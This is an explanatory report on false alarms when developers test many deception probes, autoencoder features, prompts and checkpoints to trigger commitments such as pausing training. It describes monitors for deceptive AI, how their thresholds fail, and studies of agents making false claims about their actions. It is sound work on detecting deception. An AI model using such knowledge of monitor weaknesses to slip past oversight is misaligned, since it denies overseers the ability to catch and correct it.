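# Multiple comparisons in misalignment triggers: false alarms from testing many probes, features, prompts and checkpoints

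## Internal signals, triggers and false alarms

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each of its layers, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations, which it uses to work out what to write next. Researchers can read some of what these numbers represent, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. Much of the interest in these readings comes from the problem of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned system might behave well whenever it is tested, but measurements of its activations might still reveal the misalignment.

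A developer could go further and promise to stop training, investigate or tell the public if the measurement passes some level. The difficulty is the multiple comparisons problem, long known in statistics. Developers take a great many such measurements, and some will be extreme even in a model with nothing wrong with it.

### How activations become a score

The simplest instrument is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations and scores them for one concept. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind builds them to catch users seeking help with cyberattacks. The team collects texts, labels each as harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and saves the activations from one middle layer. Every token then has a list of numbers x, and training looks for a matching list of weights w such that the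 product w·x tends to be high in harmful texts and low in harmless ones. For a text of n tokens, the plainest probe averages:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

There are even simpler ways to find w. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied whether a model represents a prompt as a test or as real use. They averaged the activations for each kind of text and used the difference between the two averages as their weights. With either method, reading the probe takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. This is a large part of why probes, once a tool for analysis, now run as monitors in working products, a shift that *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) traces.

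Averaging a probe's scores over a long text can hide a few suspicious tokens among thousands of harmless ones. On very long prompts (the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens), Kramár and colleagues found that an averaging probe missed 99 percent of the attack requests and flagged 0.5 percent of the harmless prompts. A similar probe that smoothed the scores along the text and kept the highest value missed under 2 percent of the attack requests but flagged 13.6 percent of the harmless prompts. When a score is the highest of a million readings, any one of them can cause a false alarm by chance, so even a single score has a multiple comparisons problem.

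A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation list as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. A penalty in training pushes most of the coefficients to zero. The score of feature i on a token is max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ), where bᵢ is a learned constant, so a feature works much like a probe whose score can't fall below zero. Researchers decide what concept a feature represents only after training, by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

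The number of internal signals available to test can be enormous. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on an Anthropic model, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. In the largest autoencoder, about 65 percent of the features never activated over a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves nearly twelve million that did. Google has since released ready-made autoencoders for its whole Gemma 3 family of open models, as described in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), so outsiders can measure such features too.

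Templeton and colleagues found some features for lying, deception and power-seeking, but warned against making much of their existence, since a model can have a concept of lying without lying. A "deception" feature can therefore score high, and accurately, when the model is only reading a spy story. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports similar cases from monitoring features during the model's training. The pipeline had to discard groups of flagged transcripts in which the model was merely reading about a concept or writing fiction that involved it.

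### How a score becomes a flag

A signal is any internal reading, whether from a probe or a feature, that could count as evidence of misalignment. Acting on a signal's score requires a threshold, and a flag occurs when the score passes that threshold on one transcript. A false alarm is a flag on a transcript in which the model did nothing deceptive. A missed detection occurs when the model did deceive but there was no flag. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections.

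The trade-off between catching false claims and avoiding false alarms can be steep. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run errands in simulated email, shopping and payment apps under various kinds of pressure, and used another model to check the agents' reports against what they had actually done. They then replayed the transcripts through an open model and trained a probe to spot false claims. Given one transcript with a false claim and one without, the probe ranked the one with the false claim higher about 98 percent of the time, an excellent result on a common measure. Here is what it caught at three thresholds.

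| False alarms allowed, per harmless turn | Share of the 37 transcripts with false claims that the probe caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

So a probe that ranks almost perfectly can miss four in five cases when false alarms have to be rare. The false-alarm rate in the left-hand column is per turn, while the detection rate is per transcript. The agents took 16 turns on average, so the share of harmless transcripts with at least one flag will usually be higher than the per-turn rate.

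The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which makes sense for a product with a vast number of harmless users. Someone watching for a deceptive model might well want to weight a miss more heavily than a false alarm.

### A promise that depends on a flag

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) is a primer on commitments of the form "if an AI model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place." The developer also commits to delaying deployment or development if necessary to put those protections in place. The primer's main example of a tripwire is a model's ability to guide a malicious novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model can do this must ensure that users cannot elicit the advice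 and that terrorists cannot steal the model. Part of the appeal of these commitments is political, because people who expect dangerous models soon and people who expect them never can agree to the same text, which requires little of developers until a model reaches the tripwire.

The tripwires in that primer are model capabilities. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical commitment to pause if AI shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. A commitment triggered by an internal signal goes further, since its condition could be met before the model has done anything visibly wrong.

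Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that internal evidence will rarely persuade people by itself. If a deception probe gives suspicious readings but nobody can point to a bad action, the people with the power to halt a project will probably not be convinced. The essay names some uses for internal evidence that avoid this problem. One is to trigger a well-enforced commitment that already exists, perhaps even a binding contract. If the parties have agreed in advance what they must do after a given reading, nobody has to persuade them at the time.

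This report uses an invented example from here on: *if the deception signal exceeds its threshold, training pauses until an investigation ends.* The condition on the signal is the trigger, and the whole promise is the commitment. The wording implies that there is only one deception signal, and it doesn't specify which transcripts count or how often anyone checks them. Those gaps matter because both kinds of error now have serious consequences. A missed detection lets a deceptive model continue training, while a false alarm stops a costly training run for nothing. After a few false alarms, a developer may start looking for ways around the commitment.

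### One probe, one transcript

Suppose a developer has chosen a single deception probe and reads it on a single transcript. The score looks high, but is it high enough to be evidence of deception?

The null hypothesis here is that the transcript is ordinary and its score follows the same distribution as other ordinary transcripts' scores. The p-value is the probability of a score at least this high if the null hypothesis is true. Estimating that probability requires a calibration set of transcripts that are believed to be free of deception and were not used to train the probe. Their scores show how often ordinary transcripts score this high.

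*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies a way to compute p-values that needs no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. The p-value is one more than the number of calibration transcripts that score at least as high as the new one, divided by one more than the total number of calibration transcripts. With 999 calibration transcripts, nine of which score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 10/1000, or 0.01. If none does, it is 1/1000, the lowest value possible with that calibration set, however high the new transcript scores. With 99 calibration transcripts, the p-value can never be below 0.01. This lower limit is harmless for a single test but becomes an obstacle when there are thousands of tests.

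The threshold now depends on the calibration set, which can be inadequate in several ways, one of which is being too small. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95 percent confident that a threshold keeps false alarms at or below 5 percent. If the developer sets the threshold at the highest calibration score, the false-alarm rate exceeds 5 percent only when every calibration case falls outside the top 5 percent of harmless scores. With n cases, the probability of that is 0.95^n, which first drops below 0.05 at n = 59. One of the paper's four test settings had only 23 such cases, and Gao declined to set a threshold for it.

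The data used to set a threshold can also differ from the data the probe is later used on. In another of those settings, where agents encountered malicious instructions planted in their tools' output, thresholds meant to allow 10 percent false alarms produced 18.7 to 20.0 percent on new cases. For the probe on its own, Gao estimated the probability of so large a miss from sampling luck at about 0.002, so the new cases very likely differed from those used to set the threshold. A model in training changes from week to week, so its ordinary scores probably change too.

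The calibration data may also contain some of the cases it is meant to exclude. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that this contamination usually makes p-values too large, so true cases go unflagged. Contamination is hard to rule out for deception, because being sure that a set of transcripts contains none would already require a good detector.

Even a sound p-value is easy to misread as the probability that the model is innocent. If 100 of 100,000 transcripts are deceptive, and a probe flags half of those and 1 percent of the rest, it raises 50 true flags and 999 false ones. About 95 percent of the flagged transcripts are then harmless, even though each has a p-value of about 0.01 or less. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, make a point that matters even more here. A p-value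 tests all the assumptions behind it at once, including the assumption that nobody picked the result because it was extreme, which holds trivially when there is only one probe and one transcript.

### What multiplies the readings

In practice it does not hold, because a developer has many readings to pick from. They multiply along at least eight lines.

- Features: an autoencoder offers up to millions of candidate signals, and several may have labels close to "deception".
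- Layers: Nguyen and colleagues trained probes from six datasets at each of the 80 layers of an open model, 480 probes in all, and kept the best one from each dataset.
- Token positions: whoever scores a transcript by its highest token, as Zhang and colleagues do, is in effect running a test on every token.
- Prompts: their benchmark alone has 477 tasks, each with a pressure-free twin, and a developer can draw on far more.
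- Checkpoints, the saved copies of a model at successive points in its training: Anthropic sampled transcripts periodically during the later stages of training, and each round is a fresh chance for something to look odd.
- Training runs: a developer may train a model more than once, and the probe as well. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 random starting points.
- Thresholds: a score that falls short of a strict threshold may pass a looser one.
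- Analysts' choices, which include everything else somebody tried before settling on a method. For one model, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports a sweep over layers and over the wording of instructions that ended at layer 47 with the eighth instruction.

Checking 50 features on 10,000 transcripts at each of 20 checkpoints produces ten million readings, even without counting separate tokens or layers. Many of these readings overlap because neighbouring layers carry much the same information, so there are fewer than ten million independent chances of a false alarm. Even so, the chance of at least one false alarm rises quickly with the number of readings. By Gao's calculation, a 5 percent false-alarm rate per reading becomes 40 percent over ten independent readings.

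Some variation in a model's activations does not add to false alarms. The same prompt gives slightly different activations depending on how the hardware batches and rounds its calculations, but *Same Probe, Different Numbers* compared 768 probes under different settings and found the effect harmless when the input stayed fixed.

Choosing the best of many probes is also fine if it is tested on different data from the data used to choose it. Kramár and colleagues chose the best of their 100 starting points on one set of data and reported its errors on another. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) selects the best all-round deception probe using samples that it never uses again. For the best probe on each dataset, it tests every probe on that dataset and reports the highest score, which it rightly labels an oracle result. Nguyen and colleagues chose the best of 80 layers for their probe,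 then compared it with random probes at that layer on the same dataset. A fair comparison would be with the best of 80 random probes, although luck is an unlikely explanation for the result because the gap was wide and the probe also did well on other data.

Suppose the invented trigger is in force, and the log shows one feature, on one transcript from one checkpoint, scoring higher than anything in the calibration set. The model may be deceptive, or it may have been writing a thriller. The transcript may be of a kind the calibration set lacked. Or the score may be the highest of ten million ordinary readings, one of which had to be the highest. What can the developer learn about the model from one extreme reading among so many?

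## How many alarms chance produces

An extreme reading is evidence against a model only if ordinary readings would seldom produce one like it. How often they would depends on the number of tests. If each of m independent tests raises a false alarm with probability a, they all stay silent with probability (1 − a)^m, so

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − a)^m

expected number of false alarms = m × a

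Suppose the developer with the hypothetical commitment monitors 50 features related to deception, saves 40 checkpoints and samples 2,000 transcripts from each checkpoint. A feature flags a transcript when its score exceeds the 99th percentile of its scores on clean transcripts, a rule similar to one Anthropic uses. Suppose also that the features are independent and the model is not misaligned, so every transcript is clean.

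| | One transcript | One checkpoint | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 50 | 100,000 | 4 million |
| Expected false flags | 0.5 | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| Clean transcripts with at least one flag | 39.5% chance | 790 | 31,600 |

If the commitment is applied as written, training has a 99.3 percent chance of pausing within the first ten transcripts of the first checkpoint.

Physicists call this problem the look-elsewhere effect. A new particle of unknown mass would show up as a bump somewhere in a range of masses, but chance produces bumps too. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) distinguishes the local p-value, the chance of so large an excess at the place where it appeared, from the global p-value, the chance of one anywhere in the search. The trial factor is the global p-value divided by the local one. *Trial factors for the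 look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010) shows how to estimate it with little computation. For one of the developer's transcripts, the local p-value is 0.01 and the global p-value is 0.395, so the trial factor is about 40. *Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives a factor of 20 to 30 for the Higgs boson searches and around 1,000 for some searches in cosmology. At a very strict threshold, the developer's whole run would have a trial factor close to 4 million.

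What counts as "anywhere" is partly a choice. Grosso and colleagues point out that a fluctuation that excites a graduate student with one analysis may be unremarkable to the head of an experiment that runs hundreds. They ask researchers to state which range of searches a global p-value covers. The same applies to the developer, whose chance of a false alarm depends on which readings are counted. Suppose clean scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and one reading lies three standard deviations above the mean (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). The chance that at least one of the 50 features scores this high on a single clean transcript is 6.5 percent. Over one checkpoint, about 135 clean readings are expected to score this high.

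### The highest of many ordinary scores

The developer can set a stricter threshold to hold the chance of any false flag in the whole run to 5 percent. The Bonferroni correction, which the next section compares with alternatives, divides that 5 percent by the 4 million tests, giving each test a false-alarm rate of 1.25 in 100 million. If scores are normally distributed, the threshold rises from 2.3 standard deviations above the mean to about 5.6. Even the five standard deviations that particle physicists usually require for a discovery would be too lax, because an innocent model would have a 68 percent chance of exceeding that threshold at least once.

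The threshold rises so little because the tail of a normal distribution thins so fast. The chance of a score more than t standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly as e^(−t²/2), so about m·e^(−t²/2) of m scores lie beyond t. That number falls to one at t = √(2 ln m), so the highest score lands roughly there. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, use this growth rate as the benchmark for tests that look only at the maximum. For realistic numbers of scores, √(2 ln m) is a little above the median of the highest score.

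| Independent normal scores | √(2 ln m) | Median of the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 1 million | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 4 million | 5.5 | 5.1 |

Taking 40,000 times as many scores therefore only about doubles the highest one. The stricter threshold still makes deception harder to detect. A deceptive transcript that scores four standard deviations above the mean would stand out in a single test, but in the developer's run about 127 clean readings would score at least as high.

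When a probe scores a transcript by its highest-scoring token, every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. The Gemini probe that flagged 13.6 percent of Kramár and colleagues' very long harmless prompts flagged only 1.0 percent of short ones. Two other probes built around maximum scores went from 1.9 to 44.0 percent and from 1.1 to 82.1 percent. If a is the false alarm rate on short prompts, the chance of at least one false alarm in m independent short prompts is 1 − (1 − a)^m. By that formula, each long prompt behaved like about 14, 31 and 153 independent short ones for the three probes. Those numbers are far smaller than the hundreds of thousands of tokens in each long prompt because neighbouring tokens tend to score alike. The long prompts also contained whole code repositories, so some of the increase may come from their content rather than their length.

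*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several other ways to turn token scores into one number, including using only the last token's score, or averaging over a sliding window and taking the highest average. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected uses a sliding window, with a weighted average over ten tokens, and its false alarm rate rose only from 0.7 to 1.2 percent on the long prompts. A developer can also keep the maximum and learn the threshold from the maxima of clean transcripts of similar length, so that the threshold accounts for the number of tokens. The 50-feature example assumes a threshold set this way.

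### What a calibration set can resolve

The threshold of 5.6 standard deviations assumes that feature scores follow a normal curve. They rarely do, because most features are at zero on most tokens, so the developer would prefer to set the threshold from clean data. But the size of the calibration set limits how small a p-value can be. Reaching 1.25 in 100 million takes about 80 million clean scores for each feature, which would require a thousand times as many transcripts as the whole run contains.

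Calibrating the maximum directly takes less data. Suppose the developer had 19 complete training runs of innocent models, each with the same features, prompts and checkpoints. It could put the features on a common scale and record the highest score in each run. If the new model were innocent too, its highest score would have a one in twenty chance of beating all 19, which is the required 5 percent. This takes about 1.5 million clean transcripts instead of 80 million, and it allows for any correlation among the readings.

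Particle physicists can measure how often a search raises false alarms by running it on simulated data that contain only known physics. Grosso and colleagues describe a search at the Tevatron collider that scanned 5,036 distributions and repeated the entire scan on such data. The simulations take a lot of computing, and Gross and Vitells estimate that reaching five standard deviations requires about ten million of them. Nobody can yet produce even one large language model that is certain to be free of misalignment, and a comparable test at the 5% level would need at least 19.

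The remaining option is to fit a curve to the highest clean scores available and extrapolate to rarer ones. Gross and Vitells extrapolated in a toy search. They simulated only 100 experiments, counted how often the test statistic rose past a low level, and used a known formula to calculate how often it would rise past a high one. The prediction closely matched the tail of about a million simulations. They could rely on the formula because theory fixes the distribution of their statistic when there is no signal, but no such theory covers the activations of a language model.

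Choosing the wrong curve can greatly increase the number of false flags. A threshold of 5.6 standard deviations gives a 5 percent chance of any false flag in the run if clean scores follow a normal curve. If they instead follow a double-exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the same threshold would give more than 700 false flags, even with the same standard deviation.

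Two experiments on language models show how large such errors can be. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often random inputs would lead a small model to output a particular token. They chose tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had established with more than four billion samples. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,000 times. One method fitted a normal curve to the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score, then read the probability off the tail. It did barely better than giving the same answer for every token.

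Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, got better results by fitting only the extreme scores. They measured the probability that a Claude model would produce a telltale keyword in response to prompts asking for dangerous chemical and biological information. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast what fraction of a much larger set would push that probability over a threshold that hardly any of the sampled prompts had reached. When they fitted a normal curve to suitably transformed scores from all the sampled prompts, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2,000 or more on average. The error fell to a factor of about six when they instead fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the tail, using only the ten highest scores.

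The second method is the better one for a developer to follow. But a sixfold error in the wrong direction would raise the intended 5 percent chance of a false alarm to about 27 percent, and a fit to ten scores can change noticeably with a different sample of prompts.

### Testing the model instead of the transcript

Each flag comes from testing the hypothesis that one transcript is clean. The commitment is about a different hypothesis, that the model is not misaligned, which the developer can test by counting flags. A model that is not misaligned will still have flagged transcripts, but it should not have many more than expected by chance.

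Donoho and Jin retell the story with which the statistician John Tukey introduced this idea to his students in 1976. A young psychologist has run 250 tests and is proud that 11 of them are significant at the 5 percent level, until a senior researcher points out that chance alone would be expected to produce 12.5. Tukey's test asks how far the number of significant results, k, lies above its expected value, measured in standard deviations:

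z = (k − m·a) / √(m·a·(1 − a))

On one checkpoint's 2,000 clean transcripts, a single feature should raise about 20 flags. A count of 35 would be 3.4 standard deviations above that (15/4.45). If the transcripts are independent, the exact probability of 35 or more flags is about 0.0014. This would be fairly strong evidence that something has changed, even if no single flagged transcript is remarkable.

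The count is strong evidence only if the developer chose that feature and checkpoint beforehand. Counting flags reduces the number of tests from 4 million to 2,000, one for each of the 50 features at each of the 40 checkpoints. On average, nearly three of those 2,000 counts will still reach 35 by chance.

An error in the threshold also changes the number of flags. If the developer set the threshold at the 99th percentile of 999 clean transcripts, the true false-alarm rate could easily be 0.7 or 1.3 percent. This uncertainty raises the standard deviation of the count from 4.5 to 7.7, so 35 flags are only about two standard deviations above the expected number. A calibration set that is large enough for judging one transcript can therefore be too small for judging the model by its number of flags.

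Counting works best when the effect is weak but widespread. Donoho and Jin show that when around √m of the tests carry a small real effect (about 45 transcripts out of 2,000), a method based on counts can detect it even when the maximum is not unusual. Their method, higher criticism, calculates z at many thresholds and compares the largest value with the largest that chance would produce. When very few tests carry a real effect, the maximum works just as well. If a model deceived its users in one transcript out of 2,000, that transcript would add at most one flag to a feature's count, so only an extreme score on it could reveal the deception.

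As with a single flag, the developer would have to rule out an unusual batch of transcripts and ordinary changes during training before blaming a high count on misalignment.

### Correlated readings

The calculations so far have assumed that the readings are independent, but the expected number of false flags, m × a, does not depend on that assumption. The 50 features will raise about 1,000 false flags per checkpoint on average, however closely they are related. Correlation does change how the flags are distributed among the transcripts.

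Suppose the 50 features are five groups of ten near-copies. The chance that a clean transcript has at least one flag drops from 39.5 percent to 4.9 percent, or 98 transcripts per checkpoint, but each flagged transcript now has about ten flags. An investigator might take ten "deception" features firing together as strong confirmation, although they amount to one reading repeated ten times.

In this case, 50 tests behave like five. Geneticists call this the effective number of tests, and they need it because people tend to inherit neighbouring genetic markers together. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* sets out several ways to estimate it from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much of the variation lies along each of a set of uncorrelated directions. One formula is

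effective number = 1 + (m − 1)(1 − Var(λ)/m)

where Var(λ) is the variance of the eigenvalues. It correctly gives 50 for 50 uncorrelated features and 1 for 50 identical ones. For the five groups of ten, however, it gives 41. A rival formula counts one for each eigenvalue of at least one and adds the fractional parts, and it gives the right answer, 5. The two formulas disagree by a factor of eight on a very simple example.

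Such shortcuts can also underestimate the number of independent tests, which allows too many false alarms. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, took genetic data from nearly 3,000 people with no disease under study. They split the people at random into pretend patients and pretend controls, tested 359,491 markers for differences, and repeated this 10,000 times. Any association was due to chance, so the smallest p-value from each round showed how strong a chance result could look. The markers behaved like 227,838 independent tests, but an eigenvalue method designed for another purpose estimated 33,279. A researcher who used the lower number to limit the risk of any false alarm to 5 percent would have run a risk of nearly 30 percent.

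The effective number of tests also depends on the threshold, as Dudbridge and Gusnanto note. Gross and Vitells' toy search had the equivalent of 5.6 independent regions, but their approximate formula gives a trial factor of about 22 at three standard deviations and 36 at five. They explain that the search also adjusts the location within each region to best fit the fluctuation. An effective number estimated at the 99th percentile may therefore be too low at 5.6 standard deviations.

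Checkpoints are correlated too. If the developer uses the same prompts each time and the model has hardly changed, a transcript with a false flag at one checkpoint will probably have one at the next. In the extreme case of 40 identical checkpoints, the same 790 prompts would account for all 31,600 flagged transcripts. A flag that persists for weeks may look more and more convincing although each new reading adds almost nothing. (Repeated looks at fresh data raise a separate problem, which has its own section.)

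Correlation among transcripts matters most for the count test. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that some probes for harmful intent react to vocabulary and flag players discussing strategy in a game. If a batch contains many conversations about that game, their false flags will cluster. Suppose the 2,000 transcripts form 200 groups of ten, and a feature flags either all or none of each group. The expected count is still 20, but its standard deviation rises from 4.5 to 14. A count of 35 is then only about one standard deviation above the expected count, which chance could easily produce.

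Correlation among the features has a similar effect on the total number of flags at a checkpoint. If the features are independent, the total has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 31, so 1,100 flags would be alarming. If the features fall into groups of 50 identical ones, the standard deviation rises to about 220, and 1,100 flags is an ordinary result.

Efron reports the same effect in genetics in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008). Using the correlations from a study of 3,226 genes in breast cancer patients, he calculated that a typical fluctuation could more than double the number of null scores below minus three standard deviations, even if the theoretical distribution was right for each individual gene. Other fluctuations make the scores bunch more tightly than the theory predicts, which would hide real effects. Efron recommends estimating the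 spread of the null distribution from the bulk of the scores in the same batch. The developer could do the same if most of the transcripts at each checkpoint are clean.

### Prompts chosen for their scores

This arithmetic assumes that the developer draws its prompts from a fixed source without regard to their scores. But safety testers often select prompts by their results. In red-teaming, they search for prompts that make a model misbehave, and a program can search for prompts that activate a deception feature as strongly as possible.

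If the program tries 10,000 random prompts and keeps the best, the developer can correct for having taken the maximum of 10,000 scores. But a good search uses each result to choose the next prompt, so it can reach a score far above the highest that 10,000 random prompts would produce. Comparing that score with a calibration set of ordinary transcripts would give a tiny p-value for almost any model, even one that isn't misaligned. Jones and colleagues warn that optimisation can find cases too rare ever to come up in practice.

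Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, write that red-teaming doesn't show how probable its findings are. They estimate the probability by searching in stages. Their method samples prompts from a specified distribution, keeps the fraction with the most severe results, and generates new prompts from the same distribution whose results are at least as severe. It then repeats this with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass at each of four stages, a prompt from the original distribution has about a one in 10,000 chance of reaching the final level. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of the severe behaviours studied, which were extremely long or repetitive answers.

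Wu and Hilton use a different correction, importance sampling. If the search makes a prompt a thousand times as likely as under the original distribution, that prompt counts for a thousandth as much in the estimate. This did much better than extrapolation from the normal curve, but it requires knowing how much more likely the search made each prompt. A human red-teamer who improvises prompts could not know this.

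Either way, the probability applies to the chosen distribution of prompts. Eshra and colleagues got substantially different results with different distributions, and caution against reading them as rates in actual use.

If a search finds a prompt that makes the model lie, the lie is real no matter how many prompts the search tried. A high internal score is weaker evidence, because an extensive enough search may be able to produce one in any model. The developer could run the same search, with the same budget, on a model it has good reason to trust, and compare the best scores from the two models. This comparison accounts for the effect of the search itself, just as physicists repeat their whole analysis on simulated data with no new particle in it.

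## Controlling any false alarm or the share of false alarms

A developer that tests many signals must choose between limiting the chance of any false alarm and limiting the share of alarms that are false. Statisticians have established procedures for both, but these procedures differ greatly in how many real problems they miss. A procedure that works well for choosing what to investigate can be a poor basis for an automatic pause.

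Suppose R of the developer's m tests raise an alarm and V of those alarms are false. The family-wise error rate is the probability that V is at least one. The false discovery rate is the average of V/R, which counts as zero if there are no alarms. Benjamini and Hochberg proposed the false discovery rate in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995) because one error usually does less harm among many correct results than among few. For either rate, the family is the set of tests it covers.

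As an example, suppose the developer monitors ten signals at one checkpoint and counts how many transcripts each one flags. It calculates a p-value for each count and sorts them:

0.0008, 0.0053, 0.009, 0.012, 0.021, 0.034, 0.12, 0.31, 0.55, 0.83

Without any correction, the six values below 0.05 would all raise alarms.

### Limiting the chance of any false alarm

With ten tests at an overall level of 5 percent, the Bonferroni correction allows an alarm only for a signal with a p-value of at most 0.05/10, or 0.005. Only the first signal qualifies, because the next smallest p-value is 0.0053.

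Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, give a short proof that testing each of m null hypotheses at the 0.05/m level keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 0.05. If m₀ of the null hypotheses are true, each of them has at most a 0.05/m chance of causing a false alarm. The chance that at least one does can't exceed the sum of those chances, m₀ × 0.05/m, which is at most 0.05 because m₀ can't exceed m. This is true however the tests are correlated.

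The guarantee also holds when some of the signals are real. Goeman (2022), in *Review of: "When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing"*, complains that many researchers miss this because textbooks use examples in which every null hypothesis is true. With 20 independent tests at 5 percent each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent if none of the effects are real and still 60 percent if two of them are. A procedure that controls the family-wise error rate must keep that chance to at most 5 percent in both cases.

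Holm's method, published in 1979, has the same guarantee and misses fewer real signals. The developer compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here 0.0008 is below 0.005, 0.0053 is below 0.0056, and 0.009 is above 0.00625, so Holm's method keeps two signals.

The higher limits are safe because the developer can pass at most m − m₀ tests, all of them real effects, before reaching the true null hypothesis with the smallest p-value. The limit at that point is therefore at most 0.05/m₀, so a false alarm requires one of the m₀ true null hypotheses to have a p-value of 0.05/m₀ or less. By the Bonferroni argument, the chance of that is at most 5 percent.

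Under the hypothetical commitment, choosing Holm over Bonferroni would not change when training pauses. One alarm is enough to pause it, and both methods raise a first alarm in the same cases because Holm's first step is the Bonferroni test. Holm's only advantage is that it helps investigators identify more of the signals that have changed.

### Correlated signals

When signals overlap, both methods are stricter than they need to be. For the 50 features that were five groups of near-copies, Bonferroni tests each one at 0.001, although about 0.01 would be strict enough. Westfall and Young's method finds the right threshold from the data. Suppose the developer has 2,000 transcripts from a trusted earlier checkpoint and 2,000 from a new one.

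1. For each feature, calculate how much its average score differs between the two checkpoints, in standard errors.
2. Shuffle the 4,000 transcripts and deal them into two random groups of 2,000, keeping all of a transcript's scores together.
3. Recalculate the difference for every feature and record only the largest.
4. Repeat this about a thousand times, and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the threshold.

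If the checkpoints don't differ, the real division of the transcripts is like any of the random ones, so its largest difference has a 5 percent chance of exceeding the threshold. Near-copies show nearly the same difference in every shuffle, so they barely raise the maximum. Dudbridge and Gusnanto used the same idea when they split people at random into pretend patients and controls.

After some features pass, the developer can repeat the procedure on the rest, as in Holm's method. *Multiple testing*, a set of course notes, recommends a version of this for highly related outcomes. Applying it to the example would require the score of every transcript, not just the ten p-values. But if correlation made the ten signals behave like five independent ones, the threshold would be about 0.010, and at least three signals would pass.

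The shuffles have to match how the developer collected the data. If the developer ran the same prompts at both checkpoints, it should shuffle only within each prompt's pair of transcripts instead of mixing all 4,000. If transcripts come in clusters, such as many conversations about one game, it should move each cluster as a unit. The test compares averages, so it would miss a single deceptive transcript among 2,000, as a count of flags would.

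### Tests in a fixed order

A developer that trusts some signals more than others can use fixed-order testing. It ranks the signals before seeing the data, tests each in turn at the full 5 percent level, and stops at the first result that isn't significant. The chance of any false alarm is at most 5 percent, because a false alarm can occur only if the developer wrongly rejects the first true null hypothesis in the order.

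The result depends heavily on the order. Six of the ten signals would pass if the developer happened to rank them by p-value, but none would pass if it ranked the signal with a p-value of 0.12 first.

Gatekeeping applies the same principle to groups of tests. The developer might test its main deception probe at 5 percent and move on to 50 features, using Holm's method, only if the probe's result is significant. The main test then loses no sensitivity because of the others. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, accepts such sequences as a way to handle multiple tests if the researchers register the order in advance. The risk is that deception might affect the features but not the probe, and the developer would then never test the features.

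The developer could also require several signals to pass together. This needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and Frane notes the same for drug trials in which a treatment must succeed on every outcome. Extra conditions can only make a false alarm rarer, but they also make detection rarer. If two independent signals each detect deception 80 percent of the time, both will detect it only 64 percent of the time.

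### Limiting the share of false alarms

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. The developer compares the smallest p-value with a limit of 0.05/m, the next with 2 × 0.05/m and so on. It finds the largest p-value that is at or below its limit, then keeps that signal and every signal with a smaller p-value. In the example, the limits rise in steps of 0.005. The fifth p-value, 0.021, is below its limit of 0.025. The sixth, 0.034, is above its limit of 0.030, and the rest exceed theirs by more, so the developer keeps five signals.

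Benjamini and Hochberg also describe the procedure as choosing the loosest threshold at which the estimated share of false alarms is no more than 5 percent. If the threshold is a, chance should produce at most m × a false alarms on average, and dividing that by the number of signals that pass gives a rough estimate of the share. A threshold of 0.021 gives 0.21 expected false alarms among five signals, or 4.2 percent. Raising it to 0.034 to include the sixth signal gives 0.34 among six, or 5.7 percent, which is above the limit.

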